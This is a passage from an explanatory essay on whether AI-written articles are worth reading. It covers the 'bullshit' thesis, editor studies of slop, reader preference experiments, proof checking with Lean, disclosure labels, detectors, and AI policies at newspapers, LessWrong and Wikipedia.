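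Hicks and his co-authors distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's purpose, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from its being designed to produce convincing text rather than true text. They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the program usually perceives the world correctly, when the same process produces both its true and its false sentences.

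*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the question of intentions with the idea of "bullshit without bullshitter", which covers any process whose rewards favour convincing statements regardless of their accuracy. The reward models that often preferred vague answers to specific ones fit this description. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) instead treats AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, and introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to the truth. If indifference varies between models, it isn't simply a fixed property of all chatbots.

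Critics think the thesis is too broad. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a set of slides for a philosophy talk, summarises three objections by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan. First, developers tune some models for correctness, so calling these models wholly indifferent to the truth is misleading. Second, comparing a program to a careless speaker treats it too much like a person, since a careless speaker could have cared. Third, calling every output bullshit condemns them all alike. Wyatt contrasts a list of five philosophy articles from ChatGPT, none of which exists, with a critical report from Claude that identifies real flaws in a draft paper. Calling both bullshit doesn't help anyone decide which to use.

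Wyatt therefore proposes to judge the output. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The slides include an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A tourist in Nice asks a waiter what a dish is, and the waiter says it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The tourist orders it and gets sardines in oil. The description has some connection with the dish, but it doesn't help him decide what to order.

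This definition suits low-effort articles well because it covers padding whether a person or a machine wrote it. Oddly, it also makes a reporter's carefully investigated article bullshit if an honest mistake keeps it from furthering any of her readers' aims. Frankfurt's definition excludes her article because she cared whether it was true.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) thinks that earlier critics, including Gunkel and Coghlan, did not fully answer Hicks and his co-authors on their own terms. Routledge argues that the Hicks thesis has implausible implications, and that calling the output bullshit is counterproductive in education because it undermines efforts to reduce the technology's harms and obscures its possible benefits.

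Hicks and his co-authors say that someone who uses a chatbot is a bullshitter if she doesn't care whether the output is true but wants readers to believe it. This is the most useful part of the original paper for judging articles. It applies to someone who publishes a chatbot's health advice unread, but not to the nurse who has the same program word her warning and checks every line.

### What a byline promises

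A newspaper byline names an article's writer, so readers know that a real person is responsible for the article. They can write to her, compare the article with her earlier work, and remember her name if she gets something wrong.

A byline also gives the writer a reason to check. Let e be the chance that an unchecked article contains a mistake, d the chance that somebody discovers it, L what the discovery would cost her, and k the cost of checking. If checking would remove the mistake, it is in her interest when

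e × d × L > k.

With a 40% chance of a mistake and a 10% chance that someone discovers it, a 20-minute check is worthwhile for a reporter who would give up more than 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours, to avoid being caught. Many reporters would give up a day's work to avoid a public correction. An invented reporter, like those at the Argonaut, has no reputation to lose, so being caught causes no loss unless the publisher suffers instead. If her account is right, the journalist who accused Cleveland.com of putting her name on an AI-written article had her reputation at risk but no chance to check the article.

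Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) describe a "credit-blame asymmetry", in which someone who uses an LLM can deserve blame for a bad result but not as much credit for a good one. A columnist who publishes a chatbot's elegant paragraph deserves less credit for its elegance than if she had written it, but she is fully responsible if the paragraph misquotes somebody.

An organisation can take responsibility for an article in place of an individual. *The Economist* prints most of its articles without bylines, and readers hold the magazine responsible. The same can be true of an automated weather report if a newspaper names the forecaster that supplied the data and accepts complaints about mistakes. Readers need somebody who can answer for the report, and it makes little difference to them whether that person wrote it.

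Naming a source is a promise that a particular person said something and could confirm or deny it. This protects readers even if they never contact her, because she may read the article and complain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could expose five invented members of its staff because it knew who worked there. "Dr. Emily Carter, a transport expert" belongs to no organisation, so nobody is in a position to notice that she doesn't exist. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* discusses the philosopher Quentin Ruyant's proposal that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe, so the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. Carter's quotation would be correct in a game of writing newspaper articles, where a story about a bridge needs an expert, but a real newspaper should print it only if she said it.

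A publisher with a corrections policy promises to investigate complaints and tell readers what it got wrong. It can keep this promise for machine-generated articles, but the investigation may be harder. When a reporter gets a date wrong, her editor can ask where it came from, look at her notes and find out whether the same misunderstanding affected her other stories. If a chatbot supplied the date and nobody kept the sources it used, asking it again may only produce a plausible explanation. The editor then has to check every claim in the article, and in any others the same person published the same way.

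## Can a machine-written article be worth reading?

Some readers close an article as soon as they suspect a chatbot wrote it, because they assume it would waste their time. That assumption is safe only if machine-written articles are always empty, badly written or wrong. Researchers have tested parts of it by asking editors what makes a text slop, and by asking readers to choose between human and machine writing without knowing which is which.

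### What professional editors call slop

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 people to define slop and list its main characteristics. Six worked in natural language processing, the field of computing that produced LLMs, and five worked in writing. The rest included linguists, engineers and a philosopher.

The researchers grouped the answers under three themes. Usefulness covers relevance and density, which is how much information a text contains for its length. Quality of information covers accuracy and bias, and bias here includes having no point of view where readers need one, as in a film review that includes the budget but no opinion. Style covers repetition, formulaic structure, coherence and tone. Nine of the 19 people mentioned irrelevance, more than any other fault. Seven mentioned inaccuracy, and seven mentioned repetition.

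Three copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then used these categories to mark texts. Some were news articles from Russell's experiment, including some written by human journalists. The others were chatbots' answers to questions people had typed into Bing, and averaged 55 words. The editors were told that a text isn't slop just because AI wrote it. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the bad passages and labelled their faults.

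On average, the editors called 36% of all the texts and 34% of the news articles slop. They agreed fairly well about which passages were bad. Between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's highlights, depending on the pair. The 80% probably overstates their agreement, because a text that neither editor marked counts as perfect agreement, and this pair marked the fewest passages.

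They hardly agreed at all about which whole texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two editors each labelled 36% of texts as slop at random, they would agree on about 54% of the texts, and their kappa would be 0. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. At that labelling rate, those scores correspond to agreement on between 48% and 59% of the texts, which is close to chance. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can look too low when a label is rare, but this label applied to about a third of the texts. A statistic that corrects for rare labels was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21, though it reached 0.42 for one pair on the news articles.

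The editors seem to have had different thresholds for calling an article slop. One highlighted an average of 12.6 passages per news article and another only 3.7. Two readers can agree about every flaw in an article and still disagree about whether it is slop. So when somebody calls an article slop, other readers learn little about whether they would agree. They would learn more from a list of the bad passages.

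The more passages an editor marked, the more likely she was to have called the text slop. Every kind of fault helped predict the label, and irrelevance, low density and unsuitable tone were the strongest predictors overall. The differences between them were small, so their exact order doesn't mean much. As an example of irrelevance, all three editors marked a passage about Roman physicians repairing gladiators' faces as irrelevant to its article.

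Factual errors predicted the label for the short answers but not for the news articles. All three editors caught an article that wrongly attributed a quotation to a real climate scientist. But editors have to look up a date to know whether it is right, which makes such errors harder to catch than padding. An article without the label can therefore still contain a serious mistake, as many of the machine-generated newspaper articles that fact-checkers examined did.

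### How much a sentence tells its reader

The difference between low and high density is clear from two invented sentences about a bus station:

> The bus station is a vital and vibrant hub that plays an important role in the community.

> The last bus leaves the station at 9.40, and the toilets close at six.

The sentence about the last bus contains two facts that a passenger could use tonight, and at 14 words it is shorter than the 17-word "vibrant hub" sentence, which could describe any bus station.

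Density is hard to measure automatically. One method Shaib and colleagues describe counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions as a rough measure of ideas, adjusts the count, and divides it by the number of words. Without the adjustments, the "vibrant hub" sentence has seven ideas in 17 words, a density of 0.41. The sentence about the last bus has six in 14, or 0.43. The scores are almost the same because the method counts "vital" and "last" equally, although only "last" gives readers useful information.

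A text can be dense and still useless to its reader. In an example from the editors' guide, someone asks how to run a faster marathon and reads that running is good for the heart, the mood and the waistline. All of that is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants a training plan.

Density and relevance don't depend on who chose the words. If a writer gives a chatbot the bus timetable and asks for two sentences, the result can be as dense as a reporter's version. If the writer asks for 600 words, most of them will probably be padding, and someone reading 240 words a minute would spend two and a half minutes on what they could have learned in about four seconds.

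### Choosing without knowing the author

Editors who mark faults are looking for them, whereas most people read to learn something or to enjoy themselves. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people which of two literary passages they preferred, without telling them who had written each one. The researchers had asked both chatbots and trained writers to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The chatbots used 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

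The judges were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 general readers with a college education. They compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The researchers then trained OpenAI's model further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and repeated the test.

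Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which make some of the preferences sound more extreme than they were. If p is the share of comparisons that the machine won, the odds ratio is

(p / (1 − p))².

The trained writers' odds ratio for the quality of the prompted chatbots' writing was 0.13. That sounds like near-total rejection, but it means that they chose the machine's passage about 27% of the time. The table converts the results into the share of comparisons that the machine won:

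| Judges | Question | Chatbot with instructions only | Chatbot trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Before the extra training, the trained writers clearly preferred human writing, while the general readers slightly preferred the machine's. The general readers hardly agreed with one another (their kappa for quality was 0.08), so the 57% is an average of very different tastes. The trained writers, unlike the general readers, were less likely to choose a passage if the detector Pangram gave it a high AI score, partly because such passages contained more clichés.

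After the extra training, both groups preferred the chatbots' passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the chatbots' earlier passages as machine-written but only 3% of the new ones. The cues that had put off the trained writers had largely disappeared.

The experiment has limits. A 450-word passage does not show whether a model can sustain a novel. The human writers were imitating another author's voice, which may not be their strength, and the celebrated authors did not compete. The median cost of training a model and generating a book's worth of text was only $81 per author, but the training relied on books that had taken the authors much of their working lives to write. A publisher can therefore produce good prose with little new effort by drawing on the extensive work that went into existing books.

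Studies of whole stories have had similar results. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, appeared in a Cambridge University Press journal in 2026. An earlier version describes an experiment in which 1,498 adults each read a short story by either a person or ChatGPT. They rated ChatGPT's work as better and more absorbing, but they rated both kinds of story higher when the researchers credited them to a person. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports a machine advantage of 6% for quality and 8% for engagement among 1,682 people. It mentions only six stories, so the result may depend a lot on which human stories the researchers chose.

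In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at telling them apart. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten could identify the chatbot's stories, which is below chance. That could happen if people preferred the chatbot's story and assumed that a human had written the better one.

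Smaller studies are less consistent. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) had 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT and one by the celebrated novelist Alberto Moravia. They rated ChatGPT's stories slightly higher. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos asked 58 people with backgrounds in creative writing to rank endings for Japanese stories. Endings written by a person and an AI together came first, and those written by an AI in one attempt came last.

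Holloway, in *News Summary*, mentions another study by Chakrabarty, which found that among more than 14,000 self-published books, those with signs of AI sold fewer copies. Buyers may have disliked the writing, but people who publish a chatbot's novel may also put less effort into the cover and the publicity.

### A good story and a true report

These experiments show that many readers enjoy machine-written prose at least as much as human prose. We can learn little from them about whether a machine-written news article is worth reading, because a story can be good without being true. A short story about a nurse who discovers a dangerous fault in a hospital pump is just as good if no such pump exists. But if a newspaper reports a fault in a pump that doesn't exist, hospital staff may spend a day looking for the pump.

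The earlier formula for the value of reading, p × W − r − c, shows the same difference. Fiction has no claims to check, so the checking time c is zero, and p is just the chance that the reader will enjoy the story. She knows whether she did by the time she finishes. For a news article, p also depends on whether the claims are right, which she usually can't tell from the page. The South African readers couldn't tell either, and rated false articles as very slightly more believable than true ones.

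Loth and colleagues gave visitors to JudgeGPT separate scales for who had written a news fragment and whether it was legitimate or fake, because someone can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Better style can even make the problem worse. If a newspaper trained a model on its own archive, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with novelists' books, the articles would probably sound like the work of its best reporters without containing any more facts. They would lack the clichés that might have made readers suspicious, and a detector might miss them too.

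The fiction experiments are evidence against one objection to machine-written news, that the wording itself is bad for readers. If a reporter has the facts and checks the chatbot's text, many readers may not mind its wording, and some may prefer it.

### Checking without a human expert

Readers normally want a knowledgeable person to have checked an article, but in some fields a program can do the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly a certain logic problem becomes harder to solve as it grows. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the program Lean had checked the proof.

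The following month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the difficulty of certain calculations that had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. People therefore didn't have to trust a chatbot, or a company with a product to sell, to know that the reasoning was correct.

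Lean users write proofs in a formal language in which every step must follow from definitions or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel tests each step and rejects the proof if any fails. For example, suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number is even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are 2 × j and 2 × k, their sum is 2 × (j + k), which fits the definition. The kernel checks this algebra the same way whether a professor, a student or a chatbot wrote it.

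People still have to read the definitions. If someone allowed k to be a fraction, the kernel would accept a proof that 7 is even, because 7 = 2 × 3.5. But the definitions and the final statement are usually much shorter than the proof, so an expert can check them without following every step.

A very strict checker makes the author's reliability almost irrelevant. Suppose a share g of drafts are sound and the checker accepts all of these, but also lets through a share m of the faulty ones. The share of accepted drafts that are sound is then

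g / (g + (1 − g) × m).

The careful editor described earlier misses one faulty draft in ten. Because 60% of the drafts she receives are sound, about 94% of those she accepts are sound too. If only 1% of the drafts she received were sound, that figure would fall to 9%, so she needs to know who is sending them. If a program missed only one faulty proof in a million, about 99.99% of the proofs it accepted would be correct, even if 99% of those it received were wrong.

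A correct proof can still be hard to read. Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs of OpenAI's result within days. The original had already settled the question, but a simpler proof saves time for anyone who wants to understand why the hypothesis is false.

### Why a newspaper has no proof checker

A program can read the definitions that a mathematical proof starts from, but its only record of the events behind a news report is usually what somebody wrote down. If an article reports that a caretaker said the boiler dates from 2019, a program can compare the sentence with the reporter's notes. That comparison won't show whether the reporter wrote down the right year, or whether the caretaker was thinking of a different boiler.

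A program can check some parts of journalism. It can compare a football report with the official score, check that percentages add up, or look for a quotation in a meeting transcript. Such a check would have flagged the inexact quotations in the *Suncoast News*. A fully automated report of scores or temperatures can therefore be as trustworthy as the data behind it, even though no journalist reviews it.

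Chatbots that search the web can check a wider range of claims, but a chatbot checking another's work may repeat its mistakes if both learned from the same sources. The most valuable news hasn't been published yet, so someone still has to get it by speaking to people who know about it.

Confirming every claim in an article would not settle whether it was worth reading. "Bridges connect communities" would pass such a check, and readers who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether an article was worth their time. Shaib and colleagues gave three models the same guide as the editors and asked them to identify slop. GPT-5 called only 8% of the texts slop, whereas the human figure was 34%, and none of the three models agreed with the editors more often than chance. Newer models may do better, but the editors did not agree with one another either, so there was no settled answer for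 a model to find.

### In defence of slop

*Why Slop Matters*, by Cody Kommers and colleagues, defends even low-effort AI content. It argues that this content has a social function, because people want more content than humans can supply, and that it can also have artistic value. Critics at first dismissed other "low" forms of culture that people nevertheless used to express who they were and make sense of the world together.

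Machine-written text can be worth reading when people want it for its own sake. A father who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story about his daughter and a badger is unlikely to find one in a bookshop. She may love it, and nobody needs to check it for accuracy. Friends who send each other absurd AI-generated verses are sharing a joke, which a polished poem might spoil. Many definitions would count the bedtime story as slop, because it takes seconds to make and the father may not read it through beforehand, but it doesn't waste anyone's time.

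The defence is weaker when people publish such content for strangers. The bedtime story suits one family, but 10,000 similar stories in an online shop make it harder for other parents to find a good one. The defence hardly applies to articles presented as news, because their readers want to find out what happened. Someone who enjoys an invented quotation from a council meeting has still learned something false about the council.

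Kommers and colleagues also argue more broadly that slop deserves study even if it is bad. Historians can learn a lot from what people bought cheaply and threw away. A text can be valuable as evidence about the society that produced it and still be useless to a reader looking for information about insulation grants.

### Filler by human hands

If an article is a waste of time because it contains nothing new and nobody checked it, much human writing is a waste of time too. One person whom Shaib and colleagues surveyed mentioned excessive marketing copy and rambling prose that needed heavy editing. This person objected to the "brazen publishing" of such text for others to read, but would not call a rough first draft slop. Another pointed out that notes and student essays may look like slop but help their writers to think. Private notes also don't take up anyone else's time, even if they are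 padded.

The rewritten press release is a common example in journalism. Suppose a water company issues this invented statement:

> Larkwell Water is delighted to announce a £4 million investment in its Mill Road treatment works, securing cleaner rivers for generations to come.

A busy reporter turns it into a news item in three minutes:

> Larkwell Water will spend £4 million on its Mill Road treatment works, and says this will make rivers cleaner.

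A person chose every word, and the new version is less pompous. But all its information comes from the company, and the reporter did not ask anyone else. If she had called the regulator, she might have learned that it had ordered the work after a sewage spill.

The item has some value, because some readers will not have heard about the £4 million. They could have learned as much from the press release, though, and would have seen at once that the company was praising itself. A chatbot given both the press release and the regulator's order could write a much more useful article than the reporter did, if someone checked that the order was genuine and that the article described it correctly.

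A reader who accepts articles only if a person wrote them would choose the reporter's item over the better, machine-written article. She might never notice her mistake, because a detector would probably classify the item as human-written and it contains none of the usual AI vocabulary.

### The part of the argument that survives

Whether a machine-written article is worth reading depends on whether a person or program able to judge its claims has tested them. This slightly broadens the original argument, which was that an article wastes its readers' time if nobody knowledgeable checked it or added to it. Lean's kernel, for example, can establish that a proof is sound even though it can't assess the theorem's importance.

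A machine-written article can be worth reading for some readers. Fact-checkers found nothing false in most of the machine-generated newspaper articles they examined, and a reader new to a subject can learn from an article that would bore an expert. People who read only for amusement may also get what they wanted.

Writing can be useful because someone has checked it or because it adds new information, and it may not need both. A passenger's post that the station lift is broken adds information even if no editor checks it. A careful summary of a long council report adds no new facts, but it can save a resident an afternoon of reading.

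The argument does hold for an article that has neither, if readers want to rely on what the article says. They must check its claims themselves or risk being misled, and even if the claims are right, they could have got the same general information from a chatbot, a search or the original press release. On average, reading such an article leaves them worse off. This applies equally to the rewritten press release and to a chatbot's 600 words about a footbridge.

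Machine wording is still useful evidence that an article may be unreliable. The fact-checkers found false or unsupported claims far more often in the machine-generated newspaper articles than in the human-written ones. A reader who knows nothing else about a website has good reason to be more careful when its prose sounds like a chatbot's. If she then finds a named reporter, a link to the council's minutes and a quotation that matches them, she has better evidence than the prose and can keep reading.

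## What can readers, editors and forums do about it?

A reader can often decide whether an article deserves her time without knowing who worded it. It is quickest to start with the cheapest check and stop when one fails:

1. Look for a fact, source or observation that a general request to a chatbot could not have produced. If the first few paragraphs contain none, stop reading.
2. Choose the claim you would act on and look for it elsewhere. Search for the exact words of a quotation, and open a reference to see whether it exists and supports the claim.
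3. Find out who answers for mistakes, such as a named writer with other work or a publisher that prints corrections.
4. Consider the style last. If it sounds like a chatbot, check more claims.

Suppose a reader who wants to cut her water bill finds this invented item:

> Merrow residents can now claim £150 towards a water butt, a practical and sustainable way to save. "This scheme empowers households to make a real difference," said Helen Marsh, the council's head of sustainability. According to a 2025 report by the Rainwater Alliance, a butt saves the average home 5,000 litres a year.

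The item passes the first check because it contains a sum of money, a name and a report, although a chatbot could have made up all of them. The reader would act on the £150, so she checks the council's website and finds that the grant was £50 and closed in September. She can stop there, after about a minute, with the right figure from a better source. If the grant had been correct, she could have searched for Marsh's words and the report.

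A single invented reference is a good reason to distrust the whole article. Suppose somebody checked 60% of articles like this one before publication, and a randomly chosen reference turns out to be invented in 1% of the checked articles and 20% of the unchecked ones. If the reader finds an invented reference, the chance that somebody checked the article falls to

0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 7%.

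A genuine reference raises the chance only from 60% to about 65%, so one that exists should not reassure her much.

An article's source may itself be unchecked machine text. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the technology publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. Readers should therefore trace important claims back to an original record, such as a council's own page. If nobody takes responsibility for the article's mistakes, readers can still use whatever they have confirmed themselves.

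### Rules for newsrooms

Newspapers differ on whether to allow generative AI. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) contrasts the State Press, Arizona State University's student newspaper, which doesn't tolerate it in published content, with the Harvard Crimson, which has declared using it in articles.

A ban is easy to explain but hard to enforce, as the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post* discovered with their guest columns. It also excludes a reporter who has a chatbot translate her own story, but allows a colleague to reword a press release by hand without calling anyone. Permitting AI avoids both problems, but only works if an editor checks the claims. Requiring disclosure lets readers decide for themselves, if writers are honest.

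According to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content*, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires editors to label AI-generated content in public interest journalism unless a human has closely reviewed it. This rule is sensible, although a careless publisher can claim a review that never happened.

Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) has an unusually frank label. It states that the French site's AI agents wrote the article, that a second model checked the sources online, and that no human read it before publication.

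Guest articles need extra care because the editor has not seen the work behind them. She can ask for a source for every factual claim and discuss the argument with the contributor by phone. A call also helps confirm that the contributor exists, which *Wired* and the *Mississippi Free Press* learned too late. She should also ask whether and how the contributor used a chatbot.

For opinion pieces, an editor could borrow a rule from Willison (2026), who personally writes any text on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses "I". He lets an LLM draft documentation for his software, but removes any reasons it gives for his decisions, because it has made them up.

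An editor who suspects a particular reporter can compare the reporter's older articles with the new ones, ask how they were written, and request the document's history. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, told the Reuters Institute in July 2026 that running several detectors can help, but only as one part of the investigation. In most cases the editor will never know for sure, but she can still reject an article whose claims have no sources.

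A person quoted by a press office may never have spoken the words. A reporter can write that the official "said in a statement", to show readers that nobody interviewed her. The reporter can also ring the organisation's public number to confirm that she exists and approved the quotation, and to ask about something the statement leaves out. The *Calexico Chronicle*'s reporter, for example, could have asked how many shade trees the grant would pay for.

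### How readers react to labels

Experiments suggest that writers have a reason not to disclose AI use, because doing so can lower readers' trust. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these experiments. In one, by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the headlines without human help. Labels tend to lower trust in political news more than in lifestyle news.

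Many readers don't mind AI text in principle. In the latest survey the Reuters Institute cites, a third of respondents across six countries were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article, and some of the rest may have had no view. *What the public wants* (2025) reports that in the institute's 2025 survey, trust in AI-generated journalism was low and people still valued human oversight.

Prajod and colleagues tested whether the length of a label affects how people read. They recruited 40 people on a research campus, gave each 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written, and tracked their eye movements. Everyone first read four articles without labels. Then half saw one-line labels and half saw detailed ones. The detailed labels described what the AI had done, stated that humans had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

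People shown one-line labels spent about 19% longer looking at the text than people shown detailed labels, and their eyes jumped from place to place about 18% more often. They did not rate the articles as more tiring to read. Prajod and colleagues think a short label leaves readers wondering what the AI did, so they search the article for signs of it.

The explanation is plausible, but only 30 people provided usable eye data, and different people saw each kind of label. The one-line label for edited articles was also oddly vague, stating that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed labels differed in content as well as length, so the promise of human review may have reassured readers. It may matter more in practice that the researchers had to exclude six of the 40 participants for missing a label in at least one session, although they had been instructed to read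 it.

Most of the remaining 34 participants preferred detailed labels, but some compared them to cookie banners that people skip. Fifteen suggested a short label that expands when a reader clicks it. This seems the best compromise, especially if the short version shows whether a person checked the facts.

A better design still leaves honest writers at a disadvantage. Suppose 100 people each publish a machine-written article on a site, and 40 of them check theirs carefully. If 30 of those 40 disclose their use of AI but only six of the other 60 do, 83% of the labelled articles have been checked, compared with 16% of the unlabelled ones. A reader who skips every labelled article will miss mostly checked ones, and the careful publishers will learn not to disclose either.

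Moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reported that people who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures. Others posted low-effort machine text under a note claiming that they had substantially edited it (EA Forum, 2026).

In July 2026 the moderators replaced these notes with automatic labels based on scores from the detector Pangram. A post can get one of three labels, ranging from "Partly AI-written" to almost entirely AI-written, or none. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and authors can see their label before publishing and dispute it. The labels don't rely on careless writers to disclose their AI use, but a thoroughly checked post still gets the same label as an unchecked one with the same score.

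### What forums ask of writers

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, proposes that people who post AI text on discussion sites must improve it first, unless they openly present it as a sample. They must check that its references exist and support its claims, fix any problems, and make sure that an LLM's edits to their own writing are improvements. Writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. Under this policy, moderators should treat unimproved text as spam and ban people who post it.

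Gwern's rule takes honest users no more time than they should spend checking anyway, and they don't have to attach a label that puts readers off. But moderators see only the finished comment, so although they can catch a false reference, they can't tell whether someone considered each sentence or just changed a few words.

LessWrong adopted a similar policy in March 2025. It asked established users to add significant value to AI text, vouch for all of it, and leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. It also asked them to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 12 minutes on a 600-word post. That is enough time to read the post nearly five times at 240 words a minute, but it may not be enough to check the facts. Users could instead put unedited AI text in a collapsible section if they labelled it.

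The policy also required users to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators later admitted that this had made it a de facto ban, which they enforced "very inconsistently" on existing users. Because the rule was about style, a carefully checked post could break it, and an unchecked but better disguised one might get through.

LessWrong's 2026 policy revision requires authors to put LLM output in a block that names the model. The rule covers text that an LLM wrote or substantially revised, even if a person edited it afterwards, but not text that an LLM only lightly edited or a person's own account of facts found with an LLM's help. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, including posts by established users. The moderators' main reason is the argument about testimony, that readers should be able to ask an author why she believes what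 she wrote.

Neel Nanda, who writes about AI research on the site, objected that the rule would burden careful users. Nanda dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose and edits the result. Under the rule, he would apparently have had to label four popular posts. The moderators replied that the posts were fine, partly because their detector had scored them all at zero. So in practice, how a text looks can matter more than the process the rule describes.

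Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it. A moderator answered that people, even experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging this. Another user in the discussion had dictated most of a long series for Claude to tidy up and was happy with the result, but later found the transcripts "basically useless" to other readers and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand.

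Light editing is also hard to define and police. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that LLMs sometimes added new content when asked only to improve a review's grammar and clarity. Commercial detectors classed about 3% of one group of polished reviews as fully AI-generated. At that rate, a forum that rejected posts its detector classed as fully AI-generated would wrongly reject about 30 of every 1,000 posts that people had written themselves and had a chatbot polish.

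The LessWrong announcement gives no figures showing whether either version reduced low-effort posts. The moderators' account of the 2025 policy is useful evidence about enforcement, but it can't show how many poor posts the policy prevented.

### Fast deletion on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia first focused on pages that nobody had reviewed. Editors normally discuss a deletion for seven days, but since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete some machine-generated pages immediately, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One ground is a leftover phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about". Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* also lists as grounds invented references and irrelevant ones, such as beetle research cited in a computer science article.

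The rule should rarely harm honest contributors, because anyone who reads a draft and opens its references will notice these faults. According to Wikipedia's advice page, other signs of AI writing are not enough for fast deletion. However, a careless contributor can delete the leftover phrase and leave the false claims.

Editors still had problems after the fast-deletion rule was introduced. In October 2025, The Signpost's *Discussion report* described a large increase in disputes over LLMs, including accusations of misuse. By March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about LLMs were overwhelming editors. People may have been using chatbots more, so we can't tell how much the rule helped.

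On 20 March, Wikipedia editors voted 40 to 2 to ban using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* lists two exceptions. Editors may have an LLM copy-edit their own writing if it adds no content, and they may use AI to translate from a language they know well enough to check the result. The ban most affects careful users such as those interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), who verified an LLM's suggestions and heavily rewrote them before adding anything.

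Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a series of edits by a contributor with a history of AI use without reviewing each one. The timing and pattern of the edits must match those of edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the material, but must first check the content and its sources and take responsibility for it. Bulk removal saves volunteers time, but good edits will disappear along with bad ones.

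### Proving that a person wrote it

Writers who fear a false accusation may want proof that their work is their own, but a detector's score is weak proof. In *The AI Detection False Economy*, Betts (2026) reports writing an article without AI that different detectors scored as 100%, 78% and 42% AI. One article can't show how often this happens, but it shows how much a score can depend on the detector.

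Detectors can also mistake AI text for human writing. Mantzarlis found that Pangram performed poorly on rhyme, repetition and archaic language, and created 588 AI texts with these features. Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Ordinary news articles seldom rhyme, so this figure reflects deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

Mantzarlis considers Pangram solid for measuring AI use across thousands of articles but is "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases. At the 0.1% false positive rate found for older opinion pieces, a publisher that scanned 10,000 human-written articles would get about ten false alarms. These would hardly affect an estimate of AI use across the whole newsroom, but a reporter could lose her job over any one of them.

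Some organisations sell certificates of human authorship. ProudlyHuman, founded by Trevor Woods and Australia's former Chief Scientist Alan Finkel, verifies an applicant's email address and phone number and asks them to declare that any use of generative AI was minimal. It then runs the text through several detectors, and a human reviews unclear cases. If the text fails, the company tells the applicant only that it could not confirm human authorship, and the applicant can appeal.

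Refusing a writer the certificate in private does less harm than accusing them in public, but the certificate still relies on detectors and can repeat their mistakes. Rival organisations issue labels under their own rules, so readers may not know what a given label means. None of the labels the Reuters Institute describes certifies that an article's claims are true.

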